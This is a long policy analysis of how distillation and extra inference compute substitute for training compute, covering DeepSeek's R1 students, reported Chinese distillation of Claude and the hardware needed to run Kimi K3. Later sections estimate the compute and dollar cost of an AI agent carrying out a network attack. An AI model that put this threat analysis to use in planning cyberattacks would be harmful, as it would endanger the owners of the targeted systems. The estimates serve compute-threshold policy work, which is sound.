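Grading needs a strong model only when answers are hard to check. Almost any model can confirm that 1 + 2 = 3, but only a very good one can judge whether a large program still works after conversion to another programming language.

When a developer uses the teacher for cleaning or grading, the student may never train on text the teacher wrote. Lambert adds that cleaning can take a large number of teacher tokens to produce a few good ones for the student. The number of tokens a developer takes from a teacher is therefore a poor guide to how much the student learned.

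### A student with 32 billion parameters

When DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, it also released six smaller open models that it had fine-tuned on data made mostly with R1. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists 804,745 samples averaging 5,355 tokens, or about 4.3 billion tokens in total. Epoch AI also puts the total at around 4 billion. CNAS attributes a figure of 6.4 billion to Epoch AI, but that would require about 8,000 tokens per sample, so the lower count is almost certainly right.

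One of the students was Qwen2.5-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters that Alibaba had pretrained on about 18 trillion tokens. By the training rule, 6 × parameters × tokens:

- training it once on 4 billion of the teacher's tokens takes about 8 × 10^20 FLOP;
- pretraining it took about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, some 4,500 times more.

The smaller job would take one H100 about 22 days at 40% utilisation. DeepSeek trained on the data two or three times, which raises the compute to about 2 × 10^21 FLOP and lowers the ratio to between 1,400 and 2,100. Creating the dataset took another 5,000 GPU-hours, or about $10,000 at the rental price DeepSeek assumes.

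With pretraining included, the student used about as much training compute as R1, which has 37 billion active parameters, and it did worse on every test that DeepSeek reported for both. The student kept nearly everything it had learned from Alibaba's 18 trillion tokens, and 4 billion tokens could not have replaced them, so the 4,500-fold difference between the two token counts is not a saving.

The smaller students are better evidence of a real saving. Their compute figures in the table are based on an assumed 18 trillion tokens of pretraining each. The two smallest started from versions of Qwen with extra training in mathematics, so they took somewhat more compute than the table lists.

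| Model | Total training compute (FLOP) | AIME 2024 (competition maths) | MATH-500 (maths) | GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.5 × 10^24 | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% | 65.9% |
| 32-billion student | 3.5 × 10^24 | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| 14-billion student | 1.5 × 10^24 | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% | 53.1% |
| 7-billion student | 7.6 × 10^23 | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
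| 1.5-billion student | 1.6 × 10^23 | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% | 16.9% |

The 7-billion-parameter student scored 95% as high as R1 on MATH-500 with less than a quarter of the compute, but only 69% as high on science and 57% as high on programming. The smallest student beat OpenAI's GPT-4o on both maths tests but scored 33.8% to GPT-4o's 49.9% on GPQA, a multiple-choice science test where guessing would score 25%.

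The training data probably explain part of this pattern. Maths and programming made up 92% of the tokens, and other science and engineering about 1%. Small models can also store fewer facts. A student model can learn a general habit, such as checking its work, from many examples in one subject, but it has to learn facts about chemistry or biology one by one.

DeepSeek also tried to improve Qwen2.5-32B without a teacher, through more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning. That version scored 47% on AIME 2024 and 55% on GPQA, well below the distilled student. If its answers averaged 5,000 tokens, the reinforcement learning took very roughly three times as much compute as the distillation. For a developer with a mid-sized model, distilling from a good teacher therefore took less compute and worked better than reinforcement learning.

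Epoch AI describes the R1 students as having learned from R1's full probabilities, but DeepSeek's paper describes ordinary fine-tuning on text. This makes the result more relevant to closed models, because an outsider who could obtain enough reasoning text of similar quality could have trained the same students.

### Why imitation works better than it did in 2023

Imitation had looked much less promising two years earlier. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens, mostly ChatGPT conversations that users had shared online. In blind comparisons, crowd workers rated about 70% of the imitation models' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

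On tests with definite answers, however, covering general knowledge, factual questions and programming, the imitation models scored no better than the models they had started from, and sometimes worse. They had picked up ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style, which impressed people who didn't check the facts, but very little of its knowledge. Adding more imitation data hardly helped, but using a larger base model did.

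Imitating a single skill worked much better. Gudibande and colleagues had ChatGPT write about 6,000 questions and answers in the style of one factual test. Training on these brought the student's accuracy on that test close to ChatGPT's.

DeepSeek used about 29 times as many tokens as the largest of these experiments. Its data consisted mainly of long, worked solutions to problems, and DeepSeek discarded those with wrong answers, while the shared ChatGPT conversations had no such check. The base models had also improved. Meta's LLaMA 13B, the largest that Gudibande and colleagues used, was pretrained on about a trillion tokens, compared with 18 trillion for Qwen2.5.

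The two sets of results are more consistent than they seem. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that open developers would gain more from better base models than from more imitation, and the R1 students had far better base models. In both cases, the students improved most at what their data concentrated on. Gudibande and colleagues underestimated how useful those improvements could be because they did not test long reasoning, which turned out to be a skill that models can learn from examples and apply to new problems.

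A closed model will usually refuse to write examples about weapons, but it will write thousands of examples of planning a programming task, using tools and recovering from mistakes. In OpenAI's hacking tests, gpt-oss lacked these skills, so distillation from ordinary programming work could make a student model better at cyberattacks without the teacher ever answering a harmful request. Biological knowledge should be harder to obtain this way, because of refusals and because facts transfer less efficiently than habits of reasoning.

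### Several-fold savings for broad ability

Epoch AI's analysis of the R1 students found that the savings varied widely by test. Matching the students' GPQA scores without distillation would take several times as much pretraining compute, and matching their MATH scores would take orders of magnitude more. A factor that depends so heavily on the test is of little use for judging a general-purpose model, so Epoch AI also looked for cases where the student keeps about 95% of the teacher's performance across many subjects.

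The best-documented case is Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit that publishes its training data and methods along with the weights. Epoch AI says Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size on several tests after training on a sixth as many tokens. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) claims only that the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model narrowed the gap to Alibaba's Qwen 3. An updated version, Olmo 3.1, beat Qwen 3 32B on 7 of the paper's 16 tests. It scored 78.1% on the 2025 AIME problems, against 70.9% for Qwen 3, but was 10 points behind on GPQA, where the R1 students were also weak.

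Distillation contributed at most a sixfold saving to Olmo 3. Ettinger and colleagues also selected their text more carefully, removed duplicates more thoroughly and gave the model specialised data late in training, any of which could have reduced the number of tokens it needed. And since Olmo 3.1 didn't fully match Qwen 3, the saving at equal ability would be smaller.

Counting the student's tokens also leaves out the compute used to generate them. Training and evaluating the first 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took about 56 days on 1,024 H100s, or 1.4 million GPU-hours. Lambert says the team used millions of GPU-hours, some on a government supercomputer with different chips, to generate synthetic data. Part of the saving in training compute was therefore a shift to inference. The same is true when a company pays for a closed model to generate its data, but the inference runs on someone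 else's chips.

Epoch AI's other evidence comes from OpenAI's "mini" models. Judging by their speed, they may have several times fewer parameters than the models OpenAI distilled them from, yet human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. The mini models do worse on tasks that require a lot of factual knowledge, which short conversations may not reveal.

Epoch AI guesses that distillation can bring a developer close to the frontier in broad ability with several times less compute, though probably not ten times less. It would be surprised if a student model a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same range of abilities. The estimated saving is somewhat larger than the factor of 2.5 in the experiments that Pistillo and Villalobos plotted.

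With software improving sixfold a year, a fourfold saving still equals about nine months of progress. A capability that normally takes 10^26 FLOP would also need only 2.5 × 10^25, which is well under the American thresholds but over the European one.

### What Chinese developers took from Claude

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, many of them run by services that resell access. The report does not give the number of tokens. Lambert assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange and estimated a total of 150 to 400 billion, nearly all from Moonshot AI and MiniMax. The table applies his assumption to each company.

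| Company | Exchanges | Estimated tokens | What it sought, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1.5 to 3.8 billion | Reasoning, grading, rewritten answers to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | 34 to 85 billion | Agents, tool use, programming, computer vision |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 130 to 325 billion | Programming agents, tool use |

These estimates are rough. A programming agent may resend the same files and instructions with every request, so much of an exchange could be repeated text that is useless for training. Epoch AI counted only 10 million exchanges of 10,000 tokens each for MiniMax, for a total of 100 billion tokens.

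CNAS argues that even a third of the total would exceed R1's fine-tuning data "by orders of magnitude". By Lambert's estimate, a third is 50 to 130 billion tokens, or about 12 to 31 times DeepSeek's 4.3 billion, which is closer to one order of magnitude. The companies also took unequal shares. Lambert considers DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges too few to noticeably affect its next large model, although by his own assumption they contain up to 90% as many tokens as the data used to train the R1 students. He accepts that the amounts the other two companies took could significantly improve post-training. Olmo 3 had about 20 billion tokens of comparable data, and he thinks ten times as much would be reasonable.

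MiniMax evidently thought the exchanges were useful. Anthropic says it detected the company's campaign while it was still running, and that when a new Claude model came out, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic says it has high confidence about which company ran each campaign, based on account data and internet addresses that it has not published.

Anthropic also argues that distilling at this scale requires advanced chips, so export controls limit it. That's true of the whole process but not of training on the answers. Even training a model with 32 billion active parameters on all 400 billion tokens would take only 7.7 × 10^22 FLOP, or about 25 H100s for 90 days. Chip controls restrict the earlier pretraining and later reinforcement learning much more.

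### How much of China's progress came from distillation

Distillation is common in China well beyond these three companies. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and company and government documents. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters. Others used GPT-4o to write plans for teams of programming agents, or to produce training data in languages other than Chinese. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation is attractive because a developer pays for an expensive answer once and can then reuse it in training.

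A US official told Reuters that Washington considers large-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed and said it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The documents show that people use distillation but not how much it improves their models, so they can't resolve the disagreement.

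CNAS makes the fullest case that distillation matters a great deal. It argues that well-run companies in a highly competitive market would not go to such trouble unless distillation helped them, and it cites Chinese researchers who describe their industry as dependent on shortcuts. It also says that China has few firms like Scale AI, which supplies American developers with data written by human experts, and suggests that Chinese developers get such data from American models instead.

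All of this is also compatible with distillation playing a smaller role. Buying answers costs little compared with training a frontier model, so it can be worth doing even if the benefit is modest. The lack of Chinese data firms may only mean that models are cheaper than experts. China has plenty of mathematicians and programmers, and a company that lost access to Claude could pay them to write solutions. That would be slower and more expensive, but American companies already do much the same.

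CNAS acknowledges that the effect is hard to measure. A proper test would require training the same model twice, with and without the distilled data, which would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Indirect evidence is ambiguous. Chinese models come closest to American ones in programming and science and lag further behind on abstract puzzles. This pattern could arise because programming and science are easier to distil, or because Chinese companies care more about commercially useful skills. *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (Cheung, 2026) illustrates the difficulty by calling distillation "essential" to the rise of Chinese AI in its summary and "not decisive" in its conclusion.

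Lambert doubts that distillation is crucial to Chinese post-training, mainly because the best models now depend on large-scale reinforcement learning. In that process a model has to learn from its own attempts, though another model can supply the tasks and grade the results. Answers from a strong teacher also sometimes make a student worse for reasons nobody fully understands, so using them well is itself a research problem.

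DeepSeek's own experiments support him. Before R1, the company trained a version called R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone, without first giving it worked examples of reasoning. Its score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, only two points below R1's, in 101,000 GPU-hours. The pretraining data may have included some web text written by American models, so the experiment doesn't fully rule out their influence. It is still good evidence that a company with a strong base model and a few hundred chips could train a reasoning model without distillation. DeepSeek's early attempts to do the same with much smaller models failed, which suggests that distillation is most valuable to developers who are further behind.

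The official's claim is plausible on Epoch AI's figures, though. At the rate of software progress used earlier, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would normally be about 15 months behind. If distillation cut the compute it needed by a factor of four, the delay would fall to six months, and distillation would account for most of the catching up.

That calculation assumes that only the follower distils. Leading companies also distil their own models, often from a teacher they never release. Lambert attributes much of the success of one of Anthropic's mid-sized Claude models to distillation from a larger one. China's commerce ministry says that many American companies have distilled Chinese models too, according to CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026). Distillation helps a follower catch up only to the extent that learning from a rival's model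 saves more compute than learning from its own. If the leader already saves a factor of two by distilling its own models, a follower that saves a factor of four makes up about five of the 15 months instead of nine.

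## How far inference compute can replace training compute

Distillation makes it cheaper to produce a capable model, and running an existing model for longer can improve its results without any more training. On published tests, a model trained with a tenth of the compute can often match a stronger one by using roughly 5 to 25 times as much inference compute, up to a point where more inference stops helping. The extra inference is expensive for a company with millions of users, but it adds little expense for someone who needs to succeed only once.

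### Longer reasoning, repeated attempts and long-running agents

The simplest way to use more inference compute is to let a model reason at length, so it can find its errors and try another approach. A user can also have it answer the same question many times and keep the best one. Or the user can run it as an agent that issues commands, reads the results and decides what to do next, sometimes for hours.

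The arithmetic is clearest for repeated attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is:

pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If each attempt has a *p* = 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 63% after a hundred attempts and 95% after three hundred. If *p* is zero, more attempts don't help. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) therefore warns against putting a model's average success rate into the formula. Suppose a model solves half of a set of problems 2% of the time and the other half never. Its average success rate is 1%, so the formula predicts that the model will solve 95% of the problems after three hundred attempts at each, but it can't solve more than half.

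The formula also assumes that somebody can recognise the correct answer. A programmer can run tests on each attempt, and a hacker knows when a break-in has worked. Without such a check, the user has three hundred answers and no reliable way to choose. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) analyses a simplified mathematical model in which a scoring function picks the best of several candidates. In that model, extra inference is worth more than extra training when the scoring is good and the task is easy enough, but the advantage fades as the task gets harder.

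McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the value of a checker directly in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). They let models submit up to 999 answers to each problem. In half of the runs, models were told whether each answer was right, and in the other half only that it had been saved. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many subjects, resubmitting raised scores by 25 points with feedback and 9 points without it. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of real software repairs, the gains were 16 and 13 points. Outside feedback probably mattered less there because models can run code themselves. Feedback made no statistically clear difference on the three other tests.

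McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as successful if any of its answers was right, so even the runs without feedback benefited from a kind of checker. When they counted only the first or the last answer, scores fell on most tests. The drop was largest on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, where models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. Someone using a model to plan laboratory work would have the same problem.

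### Early estimates of the exchange rate

Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson made the first broad estimate of the trade-off between training and inference compute in 2023. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* reproduces their figures for the largest trade each technique allowed.

| Technique | Training compute (orders of magnitude) | Inference compute (orders of magnitude) |
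|---|---|---|
| Repeated attempts, answers cheap to check | 3 | 6 |
| Repeated attempts, answers expensive to check | 1 | 1.45 |
| Searching through possible moves in a game | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Removing parameters that contribute little | About 1 | About 1 |
| Training a smaller model on more text | 1.2 | 0.7 |

Villalobos and Atkinson estimated that a developer could cut training compute by a factor of 1,000 by using a million times as much inference compute, but only by a factor of ten if it lacked a way to check answers that used little compute. Their general rule was that cutting training compute by one order of magnitude requires one to two orders of magnitude more inference compute. They had no figure for step-by-step reasoning, which has since become one of the main ways to use inference compute.

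On a plot of training compute against inference compute, the combinations that give equal performance form a roughly L-shaped curve. Near the bend, more of one can make up for less of the other. Along either arm, even a huge increase in one replaces hardly any of the other, so a model with far too little training stays weak however long it runs. Epoch AI puts the range over which the two can be traded at "often a few orders of magnitude".

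*FLOP-Efficient Training* (2026), from Huawei and the University of Waterloo, reports that a developer can stop training a model early and still match the fully trained version by using more inference compute. In the best case, this cut training compute by 92%, or a factor of 12.5.

Roberts and colleagues conclude that a developer who knows in advance that users will make many attempts should train a much smaller model than usual on much more text, using the same training compute. A model with half the parameters allows twice as many attempts for the same inference compute. A cap on training compute would therefore be less of an obstacle to a developer who planned for heavy inference from the start. The evidence comes from 106 very small models, all with fewer than a billion parameters, on eight simple tasks, and it assumes a perfect checker.

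### What recent models show

In an August 2026 analysis, Ruiloba Portilla studied the same question for recent models by combining public test results from the firm Artificial Analysis with Epoch AI's estimates of training compute. His main charts cover four tests: GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science), AIME 2025 (competition maths), Humanity's Last Exam and a test of reasoning over long documents. For each test, he sorted the results into eight bands by the number of tokens used and averaged the ten best scores in each band. He then repeated this for groups of models with similar training compute.

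Scores rose with the number of tokens and then levelled off in every half-year period examined. Newer models scored higher with the same number of tokens. On AIME and Humanity's Last Exam, they could also use more tokens before their scores levelled off, while on the other two tests their scores levelled off at slightly fewer tokens. The improvement from a given increase in tokens showed no consistent trend over time.

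Ruiloba Portilla's exchange rate between training and inference compute comes from GPQA Diamond. To score 70%, models trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300 tokens, and models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million. He gives the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 25, but these token counts differ by a factor of only about 14.4, or about 1.2 orders of magnitude. On the long-document test, he found a difference of about one order of magnitude.

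These figures also count tokens rather than FLOP, and a smaller model does less computation per token. Ord explains in an appendix that the standard way to use ten times more training compute is to increase both the parameters and the training text by a factor of about 3.2. If the weaker models were 3.2 times smaller, 14.4 times as many tokens would take only about 4.5 times as much compute.

The difference in size can be smaller than that. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b took nine times as much training compute as gpt-oss-20b, but it has only 1.4 times as many active parameters (5.1 billion against 3.6 billion). With that ratio, inference compute would rise about tenfold. So on this test, cutting training compute tenfold probably required 5 to 10 times as much inference compute, well below the 25 times that the published rate suggests.

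This is a better exchange rate than Ord assumed. His rule of thumb is that each order of magnitude of inference compute is worth 0.7 orders of magnitude of pretraining compute, so a tenfold saving in training would take about 27 times as much inference. Ruiloba Portilla thinks his own results slightly undermine Ord's example of a 10^24 FLOP model performing like a 10^27 FLOP one. If they do, it is because the weaker model would plateau before it caught up, not because of the exchange rate.

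The evidence for those plateaus is weaker than it looks, because the curves combine results from different models. The highest token counts come from the models that write the most, and a mediocre model that produces many tokens can make a curve flatten even if better models would have kept improving with more tokens. The token range is also narrow. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so 1.6 million tokens for the whole test is at most about 8,000 per question, while an agent may use millions on one task. The analysis also leaves out repeated attempts with a checker, the technique with the widest range in the 2023 estimates. Ruiloba Portilla acknowledges this omission and says that his data are sparse, lean towards science and maths, and rely on estimated training compute for most closed models.

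His comparison of the two gpt-oss models avoids some of these problems, since OpenAI released both on the same day and users can set each to reason more or less. The larger model scored higher at every token budget. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, it gained 5.15 times as much as the smaller model from the same proportional increase in tokens, but on tau2-bench, which simulates customer service, the smaller model gained more. Each ratio is based on only two settings per model, so a single unusual score could change it a lot.

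In general, the larger model had the advantage on harder tests. Ruiloba Portilla's comparison therefore suggests that inference replaces training less effectively on harder tasks, although he writes at one point that it does so most effectively on harder, longer ones. If a small model gains less from extra inference on hard tasks, it will have more trouble catching up on them, which would be good news for training thresholds because most seriously dangerous tasks are hard.

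### Where the gains stop

McFadyen and colleagues give better evidence about plateaus, because they followed the same model as its token budget grew. In the table, "still rising" means that, at the rate the score was climbing when the test stopped, a tenfold increase in tokens would add at least one percentage point.

| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget tested | Average gain over usual budget (points) | Models still rising at the end |
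|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | None |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | Some |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | All six |
| FrontierMath (research-level maths) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | Mostly newer ones |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | One or two of six |
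| AISI's hacking puzzles | Not given | 50 million | Not given | All ten |

There is no single plateau. Medical answers stopped improving almost at once, perhaps because more reasoning can't supply a fact that the model never learned. Hacking was still improving at 50 million tokens. If the same holds for dangerous uses, extra inference will do much more for cyberattacks than for biology, where missing knowledge and slow feedback both get in the way. (The FrontierMath result is less certain than the others, as it rests on only twelve problems.)

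Several short runs can improve results even when lengthening a single run does not. When McFadyen and colleagues divided the HealthBench budget among ten separate attempts, the share of problems with at least one good answer rose from 50% to 78%. To benefit, a user would need to know which answer was good. On maths and programming, ten attempts added only 3 to 6 points over a single long run. The newest models gained least from separate attempts, and on FrontierMath several did better with one long run.

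AISI's *More compute, more capability* offers an explanation for why agents' performance keeps rising as they are given more tokens. In programming and hacking, the number of tokens an agent needs rises roughly in line with the time a skilled person would take. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, a one-hour task millions and a week's work billions. A larger token budget therefore lets agents complete longer tasks. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens, the best models could complete hacking tasks that would take a skilled person about 2 hours 80% of the time. Raising the limit to 50 million tokens increased that task length to about 14 hours.

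The plateaus may also be moving to higher levels of inference compute. *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of model. Some benefit from extra compute only up to the most they used on any one task in training, while others keep improving beyond that point, which Tillman calls "compute extrapolation". He thinks this ability is fairly recent and that developers will extend it by managing a model's working memory better and having many copies work together. A regulator who lowered the training threshold to account for today's plateau might have to lower it again a year later.

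Still, models get the ability to benefit from long runs through training. In AISI's tests, newer models gained more from long runs than older ones, mostly because they could solve harder problems and did so more consistently. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off first. Someone with an old or small model can't get the same benefit just by paying for more tokens, so long inference makes up for weaker training but also adds to the advantage of better-trained models.

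### One attack or a million

A worked example shows how little all this costs somebody with one target. AISI has given agents up to 100 million tokens for a simulated network attack, and AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports no plateau up to that point. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, whose weights have been public since July 2026, has 104 billion active parameters, according to Yicai's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*. By the inference rule, one attempt of that length takes:

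2 × (1.04 × 10^11) × 10^8 ≈ 2 × 10^19 FLOP

That is about one five-millionth of a 10^26 FLOP training run. One H100 at 40% utilisation could do the arithmetic in 14 hours, and it would cost about $20 at the price used earlier ($100 million for 10^26 FLOP). A real attempt would take longer, as with the earlier chip times, although AISI's token budgets count text each time an agent rereads it, and good software can avoid much of that repeated work.

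Suppose the attacker's model had less training than the task normally requires. The next table shows the compute needed for the same attack at three exchange rates, in H100-days at 40% utilisation, assuming the model doesn't plateau first.

| Shortfall in training compute | 10 times the inference per tenfold shortfall | 25 times | 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Tenfold | 6 | 15 | 60 |
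| Hundredfold | 60 | 380 | 6,000 |

Even the worst case takes 6,000 chip-days, or 2 × 10^23 FLOP, about a five-hundredth of a 10^26 FLOP training run. It would cost around $200,000, which is more than most individuals could afford but within reach of a well-funded criminal group or a government. A poor exchange rate between inference and training compute is therefore little protection against an attacker who needs only one success. Protection is much better if performance plateaus at a level too low for the task, because more inference compute then won't help.

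Unreliability is a smaller obstacle. If each full-length attempt with Kimi K3 had a 1% chance of success, an attacker would need about 300 attempts, or 180 chip-days, for a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. But on a live network, so many failures might reveal the attacker.

The exchange rate matters far more at large scale. A million attempts of 100 million tokens each would take about 6,700 H100s for 90 days with Kimi K3. If a model trained with a tenth of the compute needed 25 times as much inference, the same work would take about 170,000 H100s over the same period. Rented capacity may also be scarce. Sevilla (2026) estimates in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for tokens is growing much faster than the world's capacity to supply them.

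The same difference explains why a model's ordinary use is a poor guide to what an attacker could do with it. Epoch AI gives the example of a company that uses 1 unit of compute for training and 100 for inference. If training with ten times as much compute lets the company get the same performance with a tenth of the inference compute, it can use 10 units for each and reduce its total from 101 to 20. Companies with many users therefore have good reason to train more and use less compute per answer. Someone who downloads the finished model did not have to train it and may have only one question, so they can use far more compute on that question than would make commercial sense.

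The limit on mass use also weakens as inference gets cheaper, though estimates of how quickly this happens vary widely:

- Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, find that the price of reaching a given score falls 5 to 10 times a year, of which better algorithms account for about threefold.
- Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, finds a fall of about 13 times a year since 2023, across five tests of maths, science and games.
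- Ruiloba Portilla finds a median of 73 times a year for the cost of running a broad index of tests.

The last figure is the least reliable. A weighted average of the same data gives 32,000 times a year, or 27 times if he excludes a group of results distorted by the very expensive o1. At the rates Gundlach and colleagues found, a 25-fold handicap would disappear in about 17 to 24 months, or three years if only algorithms improved.

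But much of that improvement comes from new models. In an example from Epoch AI, o4-mini needed 43 million tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed 5 million in December. GPT-5.2 cost more per token, so the total cost fell only about threefold. An attacker still using old weights would benefit from cheaper chips and faster software but not from better training. They would get the full reduction only if someone released a newer model.

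### Training a model on its own costly answers

Inference could also replace other kinds of training through a process researchers call iterated distillation and amplification. A developer runs a model for much longer than usual to get better answers, trains a new model on them so that it can produce answers of that quality quickly, and then repeats the process with the new model.

The best example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that DeepMind built to play the board game Go. As Ord describes it, a neural network suggested moves for a given position and estimated who was winning. A search program ran the network thousands of times before each move and played much better than the network alone. After 25,000 games, DeepMind trained the network to predict the moves that the search had chosen and the winners of the games. The improved network made the search stronger, and DeepMind repeated the process.

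AlphaGo Zero started with no knowledge of good play. Within 36 hours it was better than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol, and within 72 hours it beat that version by 100 games to none. Its rating levelled off at 5,185 after 40 days, while the best human players were in the low 3,000s. Without search, the final network was rated 3,055, about the level of a professional. Over some 1,160 rounds, the network had therefore learned most of what the search had discovered and could use it almost instantly, but without search it remained far weaker than the full system.

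Go suits this method unusually well because the rules decide who has won and the program can play as many games as needed. Among language model tasks, mathematics and programming are the most similar to Go in these respects. On other tasks, a model's confident mistakes could become training data for its successor, and repeating the process would make the mistakes worse.

Language models meet some of the conditions for such a loop. Long reasoning produces better answers, and the distillation results show that a student model can learn from those answers. Inference is getting cheaper. Ruiloba Portilla also finds that models have been shrinking by about 42% a year relative to the size that would make the best use of their training compute, which makes their answers cheaper to produce. But companies would choose smaller models anyway to serve customers cheaply, so the trend is weak evidence that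 anyone is preparing such a loop.

Nobody outside the companies has seen a language model improve over many rounds in this way. Ord mentions reports that OpenAI may have trained o3 on answers from o1, which would be one round. In October 2025 he wrote that the absence of a successful example "should give pause". He warned that the gains might run out after a few rounds, each round might need a larger model, or the engineering might take years. Ruiloba Portilla says he can't tell from his data whether any company is running such a loop.

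Ordinary reinforcement learning is already a modest version of it. Reinforcement learning has clearly worked for maths and programming, but doing more of it doesn't guarantee a large improvement. Ord notes that xAI reportedly used about as much compute on reinforcement learning as on pretraining for Grok 4, without a significant gain in performance.

If the loop did work, it would favour whoever had the most chips. Suppose each round used a million answers of a million tokens each from a model the size of Kimi K3. Generating them would take 2 × 10^23 FLOP, not counting any training. A group with 67 H100s could generate them in 90 days, and a company with 32,000 in under five hours. The small group could still make progress without a frontier-scale training run, but it would manage four rounds a year, while the company could, in principle, finish several in a day.

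## What hardware it takes to run frontier-scale weights

The chip-days in the previous section measure only arithmetic. By that measure, one H100 could carry out a 100-million-token attack with Kimi K3 in 14 hours, but Kimi K3 doesn't fit on one H100, or even on eight. Memory capacity determines the minimum number of chips needed to hold a model. The speed at which those chips read memory and exchange data determines how quickly the model answers and how many people can use it at once.

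### Memory sets the minimum

The first quantity to work out is:

memory for weights = total parameters × bytes per parameter

Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active for each token. The model has a mixture-of-experts design, which saves computation by using only 16 of 896 "experts", or separate blocks of parameters, in nearly every layer. The chipmaker AMD (2026) explains in a guide to running the model that all the experts still have to stay in memory, because different tokens can need different ones.

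Kimi K3's weights would take 5.6 TB at two bytes per parameter, a common format for training. Moonshot trained the model to work with four-bit numbers, or half a byte each, which would bring the total down to 1.4 TB. The published file is larger, at 1.56 TB, partly because the four-bit format needs some extra space for scaling factors. According to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3*, Moonshot also left several parts of the model, including the attention layers, out of that format.

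| Chip | Memory per chip | Chips needed for the weights alone | Practical minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B300 or AMD MI355X | 288 GB | 6 | 8 |
| Nvidia B200 | 192 GB | 9 | 16 |
| Nvidia H100 | 80 GB | 20 | 24 |
| Nvidia RTX 5090 (gaming card) | 32 GB | 49 | None |

The practical minimums are multiples of eight because data-centre chips usually come in servers of eight. Eight B200s have 1,536 GB in total, about 25 GB too little. The minimums of eight B300s and 16 B200s come from *Kimi K3 Is Here*, published by vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running models. The figure of 24 H100s assumes three full servers. Renting the 24 H100s would cost about $830 a day at the price used earlier ($100 million for 10^26 FLOP).

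A model also needs working memory for the text it is dealing with. In 24 of its 93 layers, Kimi K3 stores 576 numbers for every token it has read. At one byte per number, a million-token context (1,048,576 tokens, to be exact) takes:

24 × 576 × 1,048,576 ≈ 14.5 GB

(AMD's formula shows two bytes per number, but its total matches one byte.) The other 69 layers keep a fixed-size summary. If all 93 layers kept a record of every token, the same context would take 56 GB.

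In AMD's set-up, each of the eight chips holds about 205 GB of weights and its own copy of the 14.5 GB record. That leaves room for about seven conversations of a million tokens each at once, or about 70 of 100,000 tokens, before subtracting the memory the software uses. Newer configurations divide the record among the chips and can fit more conversations.

### How fast the chips can answer

To generate a token, the chips have to read every active parameter from memory. For a single user, this sets a ceiling:

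tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

Each token in Kimi K3 uses 16 of the 896 experts, and those 16 come to about 26 GB across all the layers. The parts that every token uses add about 111 GB, because most of them are still in a two-byte format. Each of AMD's chips can read up to 8 TB a second, so eight of them could read those 137 GB about 470 times a second, which sets a ceiling of about 470 tokens a second. If every token used all the parameters, the ceiling would be 41 tokens a second.

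Real speeds are much lower than the ceiling. vLLM's developers measured 111 tokens a second for one user on eight of Nvidia's GB300 chips, which have about the same bandwidth. Part of the loss comes from communication, because each chip calculates a share of every layer and the chips have to combine their results before the next layer can start. Using 16 chips instead of eight raised the speed only to 118 tokens a second.

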